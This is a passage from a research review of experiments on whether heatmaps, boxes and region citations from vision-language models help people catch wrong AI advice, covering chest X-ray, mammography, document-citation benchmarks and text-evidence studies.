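Most of the evidence suggests that less experienced readers follow wrong advice more often. Rainey and colleagues found that students said they had changed their minds after a heatmap in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI assistance led to missed cancers and young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

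The largest difference comes from an experiment without highlights, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise reduced the problem, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, perhaps because more than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

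Less experienced readers may also benefit most from highlights when the AI's advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Half of the cases had arrows pointing to the area behind the diagnosis. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists, which was not significant (p = 0.120). The radiologists were already right on most cases, which left little room for improvement, but the arrows seemed to help them on the hardest case.

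Every suggestion in this experiment was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the suggestion. The gain is therefore a rise in how often doctors accepted right answers, which is $H$ in the terms used earlier. This result doesn't show whether the arrows helped doctors see the disease or made them accept any suggestion. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because a mistake among only eight cases might have led doctors to dismiss the adviser. They suspect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, because doctors often did so in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays.

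The pneumonia experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had more participants than any other study here that tested highlights alongside wrong advice. Sayres and colleagues collected thousands of readings, many of them alongside wrong grades from the model, but from only ten ophthalmologists. The mammography pilot collected 736 decisions on wrong suggestions, eight from each of its 92 radiologists, but divided them among seven groups. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists and 105 such decisions, so the pilot could have missed a moderate effect of heatmaps, good or bad.

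## Whether a more precise-looking highlight is more persuasive

A thin rectangle around a small patch of lung looks more like a definite finding than a red haze over half the chest does. If viewers take precision as a sign of competence, a tight, well-placed mark should make them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. That would be a problem for region citations, because their boxes look equally precise whether the model had good evidence or none.

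In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app tended to prefer explanations that draw a box around relevant parts of the bird in their own photograph over explanations that only list the parts. One user still objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." But this preference doesn't show that boxes lead people to accept more answers.

A highlight can look precise because it is small, has sharp edges or sits where the evidence should be. In a medical scan, a small, sharp box can still surround the wrong organ. Anyone can see that a box is small and sharp, but judging its placement takes some knowledge of the image. So if size and sharpness persuade people, they should most persuade those who can't judge placement.

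To test the claim, an experimenter would show different groups the same answers, some right and some wrong, and change only the size of the mark. If tight marks raised acceptance of both right answers ($H$) and wrong answers ($F$) and left $d'$ about the same, they would be making people more likely to accept answers without helping them tell right from wrong. If $H$ rose and $F$ stayed the same or fell, the tight marks would be helping people check. As with the arrows that Gaube and colleagues tested, results on right answers alone can't separate the two cases, because $H$ rises in both.

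### Boxes against example X-rays

The most relevant medical experiment, by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, appeared in a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and is summarised in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays, opening the image before seeing advice from a simulated assistant that they were told performed about as well as experts. For each physician, the advice was wrong on two X-rays, chosen at random, and right on the other six.

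Each physician also saw one of two kinds of explanation, chosen at random. Some saw boxes around the areas of the image that the advice was based on. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the assistant had found the patient's image similar to it. Physicians could accept, modify or reject the advice before giving their diagnosis.

| | Boxes | Example X-rays |
|---|---|---|
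| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Mean time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The gain on right advice was significant (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the loss on wrong advice was not (p = 0.39). Prinster and colleagues warn that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a loss. The figures for wrong advice may also understate how often physicians detected the error, since a physician could reject the advice and then make a different mistake.

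On these averages, boxes give more correct diagnoses overall whenever the share of right advice, $p$, satisfies

$$7.5\,p > 2.5\,(1-p)$$

which means whenever more than a quarter of the advice is right. Nobody would deploy an assistant worse than that. The 2.5 points are very uncertain, though. Treating each decision as independent, a 95% interval runs from boxes being about 11 points worse on wrong advice to about 6 points better. At the bad end of that interval, boxes would come out ahead only if about 59% of the advice were right. A usable assistant would clear that bar too, but the patients who happened to get wrong advice would be paying for the gain.

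The averages also suggest that the boxes did more than persuade. Under the signal detection model, if boxes had only made physicians readier to accept whatever the assistant suggested, the shift that raised acceptance of right advice from 85.3% to 92.8% would also have cut correct diagnoses on wrong advice from 26.1% to about 15%. The observed figure was 23.6%. This is only a rough check, because the numbers are small and the calculation counts every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice as acceptance. Still, when the advice was right, the boxes probably helped by directing physicians to abnormalities they could then see for themselves.

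Results varied a lot between X-rays. On a normal X-ray where the wrong advice was pneumonia in the left lung, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes correctly called it normal, against 11 of 28 with example images. This fits the concern that a confident-looking mark on healthy tissue could mislead physicians. On an X-ray with a broken rib, where the wrong advice was a lung nodule, 6 of 27 physicians with boxes were correct, against 2 of 31 with example images. With only about 20 to 40 decisions per group, neither result means much alone.

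### Simple trust

The evidence that boxes increased trust regardless of correctness comes from a different measure, which Prinster and colleagues call simple trust. It is roughly

$$\text{simple trust} = \frac{\text{alignment with the advice, in per cent}}{\text{seconds spent on the advice}}$$

Moving away from the advice counts as negative alignment. A large positive score means quick agreement, a large negative score means quick disagreement, and a score near zero means the physician took a long time either way. Prinster and colleagues also describe the measure as "reliance without verification".

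Prinster and colleagues found that simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, both across all the advice (adjusted p = 0.048) and when they looked only at right advice (p < 0.001) or only at wrong advice (p = 0.03). This is the main finding behind the warning at the start of RSNA's release that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area.

The score can mislead because it depends on speed. If two physicians fully adopt the same wrong diagnosis, one after 16 seconds and the other after 20, their scores are 6.25 and 5. The first shows more simple trust, yet both have missed the same error. A box on the patient's own X-ray is also quicker to take in than a second X-ray that the physician has to compare with the first. Physicians spent about a sixth less time on wrong advice when it came with boxes, which alone would raise the score by roughly a fifth if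 they agreed just as often.

Physicians who spend less time may well be checking less. If so, they should eventually accept more wrong advice, but in this experiment the increase was too small to tell from chance. It is fair to conclude that boxes make physicians agree faster, but not that boxes make them accept more wrong advice.

### Tight boxes and high confidence

Prinster and colleagues varied the tightness of the boxes, but only together with the displayed confidence and the example images. The assistant displayed a random confidence between 65% and 94% for each case, with a precise box if the confidence was 80% or more and a looser one otherwise. The example images ranged from classic cases at high confidence to subtle ones at low confidence. Nobody saw a tight box with low confidence or a loose box with high confidence, so the design can't separate an effect of the box from an effect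 of the displayed confidence.

The confidence was set at random, so a tight box was no more likely to be right than a loose one, but physicians could not have known this.

The results by confidence, which cover only correct advice, are odd. Among physicians who weren't radiologists, boxes beat example images when confidence was high (adjusted p = 0.002) but not when it was low. Among radiologists, boxes beat example images when confidence was low (adjusted p = 0.03) but not clearly when it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that confident boxes especially swayed the non-radiologists, while the radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident examples.

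The result for non-radiologists is what we would expect if more precise-looking highlights are more persuasive to people who can't judge placement well. But the comparison was between boxes and example images, not between tight and loose boxes. And when the advice is right, we can't tell whether people were helped or just swayed, because either would lead them to accept it.

Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind led physicians to accept more wrong advice than advice alone would have. The small experiment by Bernstein and colleagues did compare boxes with no boxes, and the boxes on healthy patients didn't increase the number of needless scans.

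### Maps in the wrong place

Sensible placement is the other half of the claim, and one large experiment varied it while keeping the model's answers fixed. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most of them also saw a network's guess, and some of those saw a heatmap with it. The guess always came from the same good network. What changed was the source of the map:

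- Good maps came from the network that made the guess, and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face.
- Spurious maps came from a second network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random maps were blobs near the border of the picture and had nothing to do with the photograph or with any network.

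Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance in years between a worker's guess and the network's guess, so a smaller distance means more trust. The baseline was about 3.7 years for workers who saw the network's guess without a map.

| What workers saw | Mean error of their guesses | Change in distance from the network's guess (95% interval) | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
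| No help | 10.0 years | – | – |
| Network's guess only | 8.4 years | baseline | – |
| Guess and good map | 8.0 years | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 years | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 years | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's guess clearly helped, but the maps made no significant difference to accuracy or trust, whatever their quality. Workers whose maps highlighted patches of wallpaper still rated the explanations above the midpoint of the scale for being reasonable and easy to understand. Some had noticed the problem, including one who wrote that the map did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

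That comment is a decent argument for ignoring the map, since the worker could judge the ages directly and they seemed about right. The network was good, and a map from somewhere else was no evidence against it, though the workers couldn't have known that.

The differences were not significant, but the intervals are also consistent with good maps raising trust, or random maps lowering it, by 30 to 40% of the baseline. When the network's guess was poor, workers with random maps ended up 1.0 to 1.4 years further from it than workers with no map. They ended up no further from it when both the worker and the network did well. Random maps may therefore have made workers slightly more wary of the network's poor guesses. But none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Chu and colleagues formed the groups partly by how accurate the workers' final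 guesses were, which the maps could themselves have affected.

Misplaced marks didn't reliably put people off, so people can still accept a wrong answer with a poor highlight. But if people trust a guess about equally whether the map is on the wrinkles or on the wall, good placement can't be adding much persuasion either. Müller's review similarly found that factors such as the quality and visual style of saliency maps had surprisingly little impact on performance. The dog-breed experiment was a partial exception, as people agreed more when maps covered the face than when they covered the whole body.

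### Better explanations and shared mistakes

An explanation might also increase agreement with wrong answers because it conveys well what the model responded to. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), 62 online workers judged whether faces looked angry or happy, with the option to answer "I don't know". They saw only the pixels that a saliency method ranked as most important to a network, starting with the top 5% and increasing to 60% in ten steps.

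Of the three methods Biessmann and Refiano compared, guided backpropagation helped people make the most accurate judgements. With it, people also agreed with the network more often on faces the network got wrong, at least when 6 to 19% of the pixels were visible. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that more intuitive explanations can also lead people to copy a model's mistakes.

They call the rise in agreement a trend and report no statistical test of it. The rise could also come from more workers giving a definite answer. With few pixels showing, nearly twice as many did so with guided backpropagation as with the simplest method. For example, if 10% of definite answers match the network's mistake and the number of definite answers per 100 workers rises from 30 to 60, matches rise from 3 to 6, even though nobody has become easier to mislead. This assumes that "I don't know" counted as not matching.

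The workers also saw only the partly hidden face and the answer buttons, not the network's answer, so they weren't accepting advice. They may have made the same mistake as the network because they were looking at the same misleading pixels. This would be a problem for highlights that hide or dim the rest of a picture, but it isn't evidence that precise marks make an answer more persuasive.

A viewer could notice when an explanation doesn't fit the answer. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people with varying knowledge of birds identified species, first alone and then with an AI system's advice and an explanation. The explanation could be correct or incorrect whether the advice was right or wrong. Incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts, according to a summary in *Does Explanation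 Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

This is better evidence than the face-age experiment that the content of an explanation can matter. But the explanations were sentences or example photographs, not marks on the picture. It is easy to see that a sentence about a red throat doesn't match a bird with a white one, whereas a heatmap over the throat would fit both. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, reports that people's cognitive style, such as a preference for words or images, also affects how they decide with different kinds of explanation.

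### Moving the highlight and nothing else

Baer and colleagues ran the cleanest test of placement, though with line charts rather than pictures. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each of which a simulated AI had classified as A or B. A short stretch of each line contained an added peak (A) or valley (B), and random bumps of similar size made it hard to spot. A heatmap marked the stretch that decided the class. They slid the heatmap sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true stretch, keeping its colours, smoothness and general look the same. Each person saw only one level of overlap.

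After 20 practice trials with feedback, people predicted the AI's class on 20 new lines. They were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing would have given 50%. The drop from 100% to 85% could be chance, but the drops to 70% and 55% were significant. A heatmap with 70% overlap therefore lost most of its benefit over guessing, though it looked as precise as a correct one.

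Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although both groups predicted barely better than chance. This is perhaps the best evidence that a neat but misplaced highlight can leave people feeling informed. Their confidence fell somewhat, possibly because feedback during practice repeatedly showed that they were wrong. Users of a deployed model rarely get such feedback.

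The experiment measured prediction, not acceptance. The simulated AI was always right, so people had no wrong answers to catch, and they could not check the heatmap on the chart against everyday knowledge. Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct, which would provide most of what is needed to test the precision claim.

### What is shown and what is inferred

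Experiments show that boxes on the patient's own X-ray speed up agreement with both right and wrong advice, and that people often tolerate misplaced highlights. The claim that tight or sharp marks make people accept more wrong answers is an inference, because none of these experiments changed the size of a mark while holding everything else fixed. The closest evidence comes from the dog-breed experiment, where people accepted more wrong breeds with extremal perturbation maps than with the coarser Grad-CAM maps. Those two methods also differ in where their marks fall and how they look, so tightness is only one possible cause.

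A proper experiment would pair both tight and loose boxes with both right and wrong answers, and show either no confidence score or the same one throughout. It should also measure whether a real model draws tighter boxes when it is right. If so, trusting tight boxes more is partly sensible, and the danger is that people will accept wrong answers that have tight boxes.

It would have to be large as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from $F_1$ to $F_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

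$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[F_1(1-F_1) + F_2(1-F_2)\right]}{(F_2 - F_1)^2}$$

decisions on wrong answers. For a rise from 75% to 80%, that is nearly 1,100. With two wrong cases per physician, as in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, each group would need about 550 physicians, and somewhat more once one allows for the fact that two decisions by the same physician tend to be alike.

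## Region citations from vision-language models

Most of the highlights discussed so far came from software that calculated them from a network, or from an experimenter who placed them by hand. A region citation is a box that the model writes alongside its answer. Nothing forces the two to agree, so either can be wrong when the other is right.

### Four combinations of answer and box

One question in the CiteVQA benchmark by Ma and colleagues asks for the hourly cost of a technical lead and a programmer in each of a contract's five optional renewal years. For the technical lead in the first of those years, the correct table gives $170 and another pricing table gives $145. A model could answer with either figure and draw its box around either table, which makes four combinations.

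Someone who looks only at the box can check whether it marks the right table, or read the number inside it and compare that with the answer.

| Model's answer | Table in the box | Person checks that it is the right table | Person checks that the figure matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (right) | Right | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a right answer |
| 170 (right) | Wrong | Rejects a right answer | Rejects a right answer |
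| 145 (wrong) | Right | Accepts a wrong answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
| 145 (wrong) | Wrong | Rejects a wrong answer | Accepts a wrong answer |

The last row is the most likely to mislead a quick reader, because the model took its number from the wrong table and then cited that table, so the answer matches the evidence. A person who makes both checks catches both wrong answers but also rejects the right answer in the second row. To see that that answer is right, they have to look outside the box and find the correct table.

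When a model highlights part of a photograph or medical scan, viewers can check whether the region is a sensible place to look, but they have to interpret the image themselves to check any further. A box on an X-ray, for example, surrounds a patch of lung and contains no text that could contradict the answer "pneumonia".

### How often the answer and the box disagree

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which average about 41 pages. A model had to answer each question and box the complete paragraphs, tables or figures that supported its answer. To pass, the answer had to score at least 4 out of 5 from a vision-language model acting as judge. The citation also had to either score at least 4 out of 5 for supporting the answer or match at least 60% of the crucial elements with an overlap of 0.5 or more.

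Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, passing on 76.0% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 passed on 59.0%. Among open models, which anyone can download, Qwen3-VL-235B did best, with 22.5%. None of the five small open models passed on more than 11.1%.

Ma and colleagues sorted each model's failures by cause and found that badly fitted boxes explained few of them. In 1.0% to 5.0% of failures, the answer was right and the box was on the right element but fitted badly. In another 34.8% to 51.7%, the answer was right but the model cited the wrong page, cited the wrong element or gave no box. The rest, roughly 43% to 64%, were wrong answers.

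In the second row of the table above, GPT-5.4 gave the correct hourly rates for the renewal years but put its box around the other pricing table. A manager who checked the box would have seen $145 where the answer had $170 and wrongly concluded that the model had misread the contract.

A model can also get both the answer and the citation wrong. When asked how much an energy gap in the compound niobium dioxide widens, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 0.20 electronvolts instead of the correct 0.26 and cited an irrelevant part of the paper. The box around that part would help a reader who knew enough physics to see that it was irrelevant.

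The breakdown of failures is a better guide to how often a model gives a right answer with a wrong box than the gap between its answer and joint scores. If GPT-5.4 falls within the range that Ma and colleagues give, 14% to 21% of its responses were right answers with a wrong or missing citation. Its average answer score of 87.1 was 28 points higher than its joint score of 59.0, but the answer score averages grades from 0 to 5, rescaled to 100, so partly correct answers raise it too.

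The same calculation for the best system gives 8% to 12%, with wrong answers making up another 10% to 15%. This allows a rough test of whether it pays to reject every answer that has a bad citation. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $q_1$ the share of right answers with a good citation and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers with a good citation. Rejecting on a bad citation gives more correct decisions than accepting everything only if

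$$(1-p)(1-q_0) > p\,(1-q_1)$$

Rejecting every answer with a bad citation helps only if it catches more wrong answers than it throws away right ones. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 76 are right with good citations, 10 are right with bad ones and 14 are wrong. A person who accepts everything is right 86 times. A person who rejects every bad citation does better only if more than 10 of the 14 wrong answers have one. The breakdown by Ma and colleagues doesn't show how many do, because it groups all wrong answers together regardless of their citations.

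So when a strong model gives a bad box, reading the rest of the document makes more sense than rejecting the answer outright. Rejecting outright would be worse with the best open model because, on the same assumption about its failures, at least half of its right answers came with a wrong or missing citation.

A good box is some evidence that the answer is right. Ma and colleagues found that answers tended to improve as citations improved, except among the poorest citations. But this trend across many questions doesn't show how often a good citation accompanies a wrong answer.

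Reading the area around the box may also help. Gemini 3 Flash cited 91.8% of the pages that held crucial evidence, but its boxes matched only 45.4% of the crucial elements. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 83.4% and 31.0%. A reader who checks the whole cited page will find the evidence much more often than one who reads only inside the box.

Page resolution affects boxes more than answers. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels, the joint score of Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its average answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. An application that shrinks scans to save computing costs could therefore keep most of its right answers but lose about half of its good citations. The gap between open and proprietary models is also partly due to image size, since most of the open models received smaller page images.

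The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, is another source of error. It graded every model, including itself. On 200 sampled responses, its average grades were within 0.16 points of those of human experts on the five-point scale, but close averages don't show that it agreed with the experts on each response.

### Boxes on cancer referral forms

*RAPTOR+* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read urgent referral forms for suspected bowel cancer. The forms were synthetic but had handwriting, crossings-out and missing entries like real ones. For each field, such as a symptom or a test result, the model had to give the value and a box around the place where it appears on the form. A wrong box could waste the time of cancer clinic staff who are already short of it. The study used 176 forms for training and 47 for testing.

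They scored the boxes in two ways. The strict score uses the same overlap as CiteVQA, with a threshold of 0.5. The lenient score, which they call audit precision, asks only whether at least half of the model's box lies on the true evidence:

$$\text{IoP} = \frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{area of the model's box}}$$

The difference is large for thin lines of text. If a line is 30 pixels high and a box of the same size sits 12 pixels too low, the two share 18 pixels of height and together cover 42. The overlap is 0.43, so the box fails the strict test, but it passes the lenient one because 60% of the box is on the line. On these forms, 12 pixels is about 5 units on a scale from 0 to 1000.

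Both scores in the table also require the right value.

| Model | Values read correctly | Right value, box passes strict test | Right value, box passes lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 1.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.3% | 8.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4% | 6.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on these forms | 96.1% | 60.6% | 75.4% |

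Claude Opus 4.6 read the forms about as well as any model that hadn't trained on them. It gave boxes for 81.9% of the fields, but almost none of the boxes were useful. If the reported percentages all refer to the same fields, at least 76% of the fields had a correct value and a box in the wrong place.

A result this low could be due to a coordinate error. Models differ in how they number positions on a page, and Abioye and colleagues converted each model's numbers to a common scale. An error in that conversion would shift every box and could produce the same pattern of accurate reading and badly placed boxes. About 41% of the model's boxes touched some true piece of evidence, so they weren't all far off. A hospital whose software used the same coordinate assumptions would show its staff the same boxes, whatever the cause.

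Abioye and colleagues consider such boxes worse than none, because a clinician auditing the record with them would look in the wrong place for nearly every field. They didn't test this with clinicians. Boxes that are nearly always wrong may be fairly harmless, since people would probably learn to ignore them and find the labelled field themselves. A model whose boxes are usable for three fields in four could be harder to handle, because users have reason to rely on them and will sometimes be misled.

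Training on the task made the boxes much more accurate, raising the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the strict test from 6.2% to 60.6%. But the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, went from giving no boxes to giving them for 87.6% of the fields, and only 32.9% of the fields had both a right value and a box that passed the lenient test. Its users would have gone from seeing no evidence to seeing boxes that were often in the wrong place.

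Both benchmarks cover models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well draw better boxes. The finding more likely to last is that a model's reading ability poorly predicts how well it can mark the region that supports its answer.

### The right region with the wrong answer

A well-placed box with a wrong answer is the worst combination for a person who checks where the box is. The evidence that this combination occurs is less direct. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attention, the weights a model gives to each part of its input as it works out an answer. They compared attention on the parts of pictures that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer with attention on the rest.

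Vision-language models process their input in layers. The early layers attended mainly to the text of the question, while the later ones concentrated on small parts of the picture. These parts tended to be the marked evidence, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right part of a picture of a Logitech product but wrongly answered "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in the training text and that this association overrode the picture.

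They also chose the layers whose attention best matched the human marks, darkened the parts of the picture outside the area those layers focused on, and asked the question again. The four Qwen and Gemma models in the experiment then gave exactly the right answer 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points more often. This supports the view that the models had located useful evidence and failed to use it. But these models had originally been wrong on 27% to 43% of the questions, so most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the likely evidence highlighted.

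A heatmap made from these layers would therefore often mark the right region even when the answer is wrong. A written box might not, because the model generates its coordinates as text and they needn't follow its attention. In an experiment on the source documents, Ma and colleagues gave four Qwen models only the pages that contained the evidence, so the models no longer had to find them. The average answer score rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points but reached only 71 to 85 out of 100. The models evidently still make some errors when they have the right page, and a citation to that page can't expose those errors.

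### How people use evidence in text

Neither benchmark showed its boxes to people, so the results show how a reader could go wrong but not how often this happens. Experiments with written text have tested what people do with the evidence that accompanies a language model's answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a written explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both an explanation and links. In the table, $d'$ is calculated from the published averages.

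| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Detection rate | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two columns because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is the effect designers hope region citations will have. But people who saw only sources still accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers.

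Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open any. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so what they read may not explain all of the difference. In an earlier study by the same team, in which 16 people talked through their reasoning as they worked, the click rate was 63.8%. People probably check more when they know someone is watching.

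An explanation can reveal an error if it contradicts itself. Theta's answer on Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations had such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The closest equivalent for a region citation is a box whose contents disagree with the answer, which readers can notice only if they read the box.

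Text experiments also suggest that people check the evidence less when the model explains its answer in writing. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged claims with the help of an AI system's verdicts and could open the underlying evidence. They relied on the evidence in every version of the experiment, but used it less when they also had a written explanation, and returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

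*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's explanation with the source text as aids for checking the model's answers. Participants checked facts that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A language model generated plausible errors, such as Alberta in Canada instead of Scotland, and the researchers checked and lightly edited them. One group saw the whole article, another saw a language model's explanation, and a third saw the three paragraphs that a simple search program found to share the most relevant words with the answer.

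People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people with the whole article, and faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but they were less likely to detect the errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that the problem was worse for complex answers, such as a study's main finding, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may serve people better for these. An excerpt can omit a qualification that changes the meaning, and a reader who sees only the excerpt has no reason to suspect the omission.

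The prompt explains part of the result, because it instructed the model to justify the answer whether or not the answer was right. The model sometimes objected, but explanations written under that instruction will tend to defend errors. The comparison is still relevant to everyday use, since a model that has just given a wrong answer will often go on to support it.

Highlights inside text can help people check answers faster. In the user study in *HoT* (2025), a language model marked the facts in its reasoning that came from the question. People then judged whether its answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. Half of the 240 responses were wrong. People took 47 seconds per response with the marks and 62 without. Faster checking is valuable if people catch as many errors as before. In the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians also decided faster with boxes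 but were no better at detecting wrong advice.

People don't necessarily perform better with highlights they find helpful. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people a passage, a question and an AI system's answer, which was right half the time. Some saw the words that a saliency method had marked as important, others saw words that people had marked, and control groups saw no explanation. Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the computed ones, but performance didn't differ significantly between the groups. Across all participants, those who trusted the system less and were less satisfied with the explanations generally did better. Pafla and colleagues note that some distrust is useful when half the answers are wrong, so the correlation might be weaker with a more accurate system.

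### What carries over to images

A region citation, like a retrieved passage, shows the reader the source itself, whereas an explanation gives the model's account of it. If this is why passages worked better than explanations for Irons and colleagues, boxes on documents should have some of the same advantage. A box on a single picture is also easier to consult than a web link because the viewer sees it without clicking. This convenience largely disappears with a 40-page contract, since the reader still has to go to the cited page.

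However, the evidence in the text experiments was better than the boxes current models draw. Kim and colleagues used sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and they warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Irons and colleagues used a search program that copied paragraphs from the right article every time. Results on both benchmarks suggest that a region citation will often point to the wrong element, even when the model has read the document correctly. The same model produces the answer and the box, so a misunderstanding that leads to a wrong answer can also lead to a wrong box.

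Vision-language models usually return a box with written text, and the text may weaken the benefit of the box. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to the sources lowered the detection rate from 31.8% to 23.1%. If the same effect occurs with images, a fluent paragraph about a shadow on the lung could make a viewer less likely to examine the shadow.

The largest difference is in what the viewer has to know. Anyone who can read can see that 145 isn't 170, so a lay person can use a box on a contract to catch an error without knowing anything about contracts. A box around a mole contains no words to compare with the diagnosis, so the viewer has to recognise what a melanoma looks like, and a person who could do that reliably would have less need of the model.

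## Highlights and interfaces that make people check

A box around a price in a contract is useful because reading one number takes far less work than searching 40 pages for it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A highlight therefore has to make the answer easier to verify than to work out again, and showing people what influenced the model is not enough.

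### The cost of a check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as a choice. Accepting an AI's answer takes no effort, while checking it or doing the task alone does. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as the task itself. To check an AI's estimate of the calories in a photographed meal, for example, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

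The argument can be put in symbols. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is right, $q$ the chance that a person who checks ends up with the right answer, $B$ the value of a right answer to that person, and $k$ the cost of checking in the same units. Checking beats accepting when

$$(q - p)\,B > k$$

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always finds the truth. A check is then worth 10 cents. If the AI were right 98% of the time, a check would be worth one cent, so better models give people less reason to check any single answer. A highlight can help by making answers easier to check.

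Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either as a coloured line on the maze or as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

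On 10 by 10 mazes, the coloured line made no difference, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. On 25 by 25 mazes, people with the line accepted fewer wrong exits than people with the written moves, but not clearly fewer than people who saw only the suggestion. On 50 by 50 mazes, people with the line accepted fewer wrong exits than either group. In an additional analysis, the line also raised accuracy on these mazes, so people weren't simply rejecting every suggestion. The written moves were no better than the suggestion alone at any size. They described the same path as the line, but a long list of moves is hard to follow through a maze.

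In another experiment, 114 people solved half of their large mazes for a bonus of one cent each and the other half for 50 cents each. They accepted fewer wrong exits in the mazes with the higher bonus.

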